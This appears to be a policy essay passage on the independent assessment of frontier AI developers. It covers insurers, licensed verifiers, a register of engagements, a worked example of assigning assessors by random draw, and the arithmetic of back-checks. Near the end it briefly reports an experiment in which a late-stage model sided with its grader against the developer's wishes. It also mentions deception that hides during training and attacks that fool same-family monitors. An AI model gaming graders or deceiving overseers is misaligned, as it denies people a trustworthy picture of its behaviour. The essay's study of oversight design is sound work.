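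Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that most insurers have decided not to cover AI liability for now, and that the few that do take very different approaches. Even if all of them are honest, these differences give a developer plenty of room to shop for a favorable insurer.

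Supporters can reply that compulsory insurance would let insurers demand access as a condition of cover. This seems most promising for frequent, moderate harms, because insurers can learn from the claims. It would probably do less for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Would competing verifiers become stricter?

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants governments to set safety outcomes and license several IVOs to check whether AI systems meet them. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* predicts a "race to the top", in which developers earn a trusted seal and gain an advantage over less careful competitors. An IVO would lose its licence if it stopped being independent of industry. Fathom also argues that specialists can update their methods faster than governments can change regulations.

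Competition can improve quality when customers want an accurate verdict and can tell which assessors provide one. There is some support for this from American audit firms, which gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones. A hospital choosing an AI system might similarly prefer one with a certificate from a strict IVO. But the developer chooses the IVO, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers. Vehicle inspections are a closer comparison, because people other than the driver breathe most of the pollution. Barahona and colleagues found that licensed stations in Chile passed more cars once a competitor arrived.

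A government that licenses IVOs can punish a lenient one by revoking its licence. In one version of this proposal, every developer the IVO certified would also lose the legal protection that came with the certificate, which would give developers a reason to avoid an IVO that seemed too easy. However, a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of an IVO that had certified several major developers, since this would penalise all of them at once.

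Fathom itself says that checks on catastrophic risks should be mandatory, and that a competitive marketplace is better suited to voluntary certification. For the mandatory checks, a regulator could keep several licensed IVOs but assign them to developers. This would preserve some variety of methods, although IVOs would no longer compete for clients. Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme to do this.

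### Government evaluators

Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do everything an outside evaluator does, from testing models to judging the overall risk. The agency might eventually replace private evaluators. A developer could then go nowhere else for the required assessment, and an agency with its own budget would not need the developer's business.

Governments may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and an agency's budget can fall after an election. Officials may also be lenient because they want their country's AI industry to succeed. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that hiring is possible, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million in annual funding. Since there are only a few frontier developers, a government could assess the most dangerous systems itself and leave the rest to private assessors. It is harder to guard against a government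 that wants lenient assessments, though publishing the reasoning behind each assessment would let outsiders object.

### A register of every engagement

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public lists of qualified assessors, with checks on their competence and published disciplinary decisions. These lists would show who is allowed to assess AI systems but not which developers had hired or dropped each assessor.

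A register of engagements would fill that gap. When a developer and an assessor signed a contract, they would record their names, the system, the scope and the expected finishing date. They would later add how the engagement ended and where to find the report. If the engagement ended early, each side would give its reason separately, as American companies and their departing auditors already do. Readers could then tell whether a system passed its first assessment or only its second. In the invented example with 1,000 AI systems, those that passed only the second were about five times as likely to be unsafe as those that passed the first.

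Developers would object that the register would reveal unreleased models and discourage them from inviting harsh testers to look for faults in private. Entries could be visible only to a regulator until the model's release. The register could also label private testing separately, provided the developer never cited the results as evidence of safety. A developer could still call three assessors before signing with one, so the register should probably cover serious enquiries as well as contracts, though that would be harder to enforce.

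A register could start sooner than the other designs because it doesn't need more assessors or an agreed way to measure risk. It would also give researchers records of replaced assessors, which they now lack.

### Assigning four assessors to six developers

Suppose a law covers six developers, A to F, and an agency has approved four assessors, W to Z. Each assessor can do two jobs a year, for a total of eight, which is enough for one assessment of each developer and two back-checks. Some assessors have conflicts of interest, so the agency publishes a list of forbidden pairs before the draw.

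The agency could make eight cards, two for each assessor, shuffle them and deal one to each developer. If any developer gets a forbidden assessor, the agency reshuffles all the cards and deals again. With the conflicts below, about one deal in three is acceptable. Software can repeat the deal until one is acceptable, using random numbers that neither the agency nor the developers control.

| Developer | Forbidden assessor | First deal | Second deal | Back-check |
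|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | W, whose lead reviewer recently left A | Z | Y | None |
| B | X, which sells consulting to B | Y | Z | W |
| C | X, whose founder owns shares in C | X | W | None |
| D | Y, whose director is married to a manager at D | W | X | None |
| E | None | Z | Y | X |
| F | None | X | Z | None |

The first deal fails because C gets X. The second works and leaves one W card and one X card, so W and X do the back-checks. After the reports come in, the agency draws two developers to back-check, here B and E. X can't check B, so W checks B and X checks E. If W and X could not be matched to the developers drawn, the agency would draw again.

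The draw takes place after the reports arrive so that no assessor can know in advance whether anyone will check its work. On average, a report has a one-in-three chance of a back-check.

Suppose the scheme costs $14 million in total, with each assessment costing $2 million, each back-check $500,000 and the agency's administration $1 million. If the six developers together spend $280 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.005% of that spending would cover it. A developer that spends $100 billion would pay $5 million and one that spends $5 billion would pay $250,000, regardless of the assessor or the verdict. The rate that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would raise ten times as much, and in this example finding assessors is much harder than finding the money.

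A developer could still try to influence the draw by creating a conflict of interest. If Y were the strictest assessor, A might offer it a consulting contract or recruit one of its reviewers. The agency would need to ban assessors from selling developers other services and investigate any conflict that appeared shortly before a draw.

### How many reports need a back-check?

An assigned assessor may still soften a report, perhaps because it hopes for research access or its staff hope for jobs. Let G be the value of what it gains by softening and L the value of what it loses if a back-check exposes it. If the agency checks a share q of reports, and every check detects softening, the expected loss from softening is q × L. Softening benefits the assessor only if G is greater than this loss, so the agency deters it when q is greater than G/L.

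If G is $400,000 and L is $2 million in lost assignments, the agency must check more than 20% of reports for the expected loss to exceed G. Checking one in three would be enough because it makes the expected loss about $667,000, whereas checking one in ten makes it only $200,000.

If a back-check detects softening with probability d, the expected loss becomes q × d × L, and the required rate rises to G/(dL).

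| Chance that a back-check detects softening | Share of reports the agency must check | Does checking one in three deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 20% | Yes |
| 75% | More than 27% | Yes |
| 50% | More than 40% | No |
| 20% or less | Even checking every report is not enough | No |

The value of d could be high for capability tests, which a second team can repeat, but it may be small for a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low.

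Back-checkers may also accuse honest assessors. If they do so with probability f, honest assessors face an expected loss too, and the required checking rate becomes G/((d − f)L). With d at 50% and f at 10%, the agency must check more than half of all reports. Even when it checks only a third, an honest assessor expects to lose about $67,000 per report, and might refuse the work or write whatever they think the checker will accept.

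The calculation also shows why back-checks work better when the developer doesn't choose the assessor. If a soft report wins the assessor another $2 million contract, the gain from softening (G) rises to $2.4 million, which is more than the loss if caught (L). No amount of checking would then deter softening without a heavier penalty.

The threat of a heavier penalty may not be credible when assessors are scarce. If the agency in the example suspended one of its four assessors, the other three could do only six jobs, which would cover the assessments but leave nobody to do back-checks.

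### Problems particular to AI

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that licensing IVOs would turn independent verification into a field of its own and attract engineers to it. Guaranteed work and steady funding should bring in more people, but training them takes time. Until enough assessors are trained, an agency could reserve random assignment for the most dangerous models. It could also let a qualified lead assessor bring in academics or security firms for parts of the work.

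Assigning assessors at random also gives strangers access to valuable secrets. Anthropic would require evaluators to protect sensitive models in proportion to the damage that misuse or theft could cause. AVERI's test of a Google model, in which neither side saw the other's secrets, shows that technology can reduce the problem. MINT Research reports that the protection should add less than 5% to computing costs, though legal agreements and code review take a lot of effort. Google's own services helped verify what the processor had run, and AVERI could not inspect all the code, so the system still required some trust in Google. It also wouldn't help assessors review a risk report, because they have to read internal documents and question staff.

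Many qualified assessors used to work for developers or might want to. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees may hold shares they can't yet sell. Anthropic suggests disclosing such interests and perhaps requiring a waiting period between jobs. Strict limits would shrink an already small pool of assessors, so an agency might let a former employee answer narrow technical questions but not lead the assessment or decide the verdict. A reviewer who hopes to join the developer later is harder to identify, but a waiting period after the assessment would at least make a job offer less useful as a reward.

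Assessors' politics are also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI catastrophes. The concern is fair, because an assessor can be too alarmed as well as too lenient. But letting developers reject assessors for their views would give them another way to shop. In the example, if each developer could veto one assessor without giving reasons, all six might veto the strictest, which would then get no work. It would be safer to make developers prove a specific conflict of interest to someone independent. Assessors would need a right of appeal too, because officials could also use political objections to remove a critic.

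Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine how developers train models, as well as the finished product, because signs of deception might appear during training and then become hard to detect. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Two honest assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same developer if they examined different stages. An agency that assigns assessors also needs to decide which versions they must examine, because a developer that chooses the versions can still influence the conclusion.

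Assessors increasingly have AI tools, and these can miss the same faults as the developer. *Who Audits Whom* warns that an attack that fools one model tends to fool a monitor from the same family. Suppose a developer's system and an assessor's AI tool each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both, but this rises to 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. An agency could require assessors to use at least one tool built on another company's model, though models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes.
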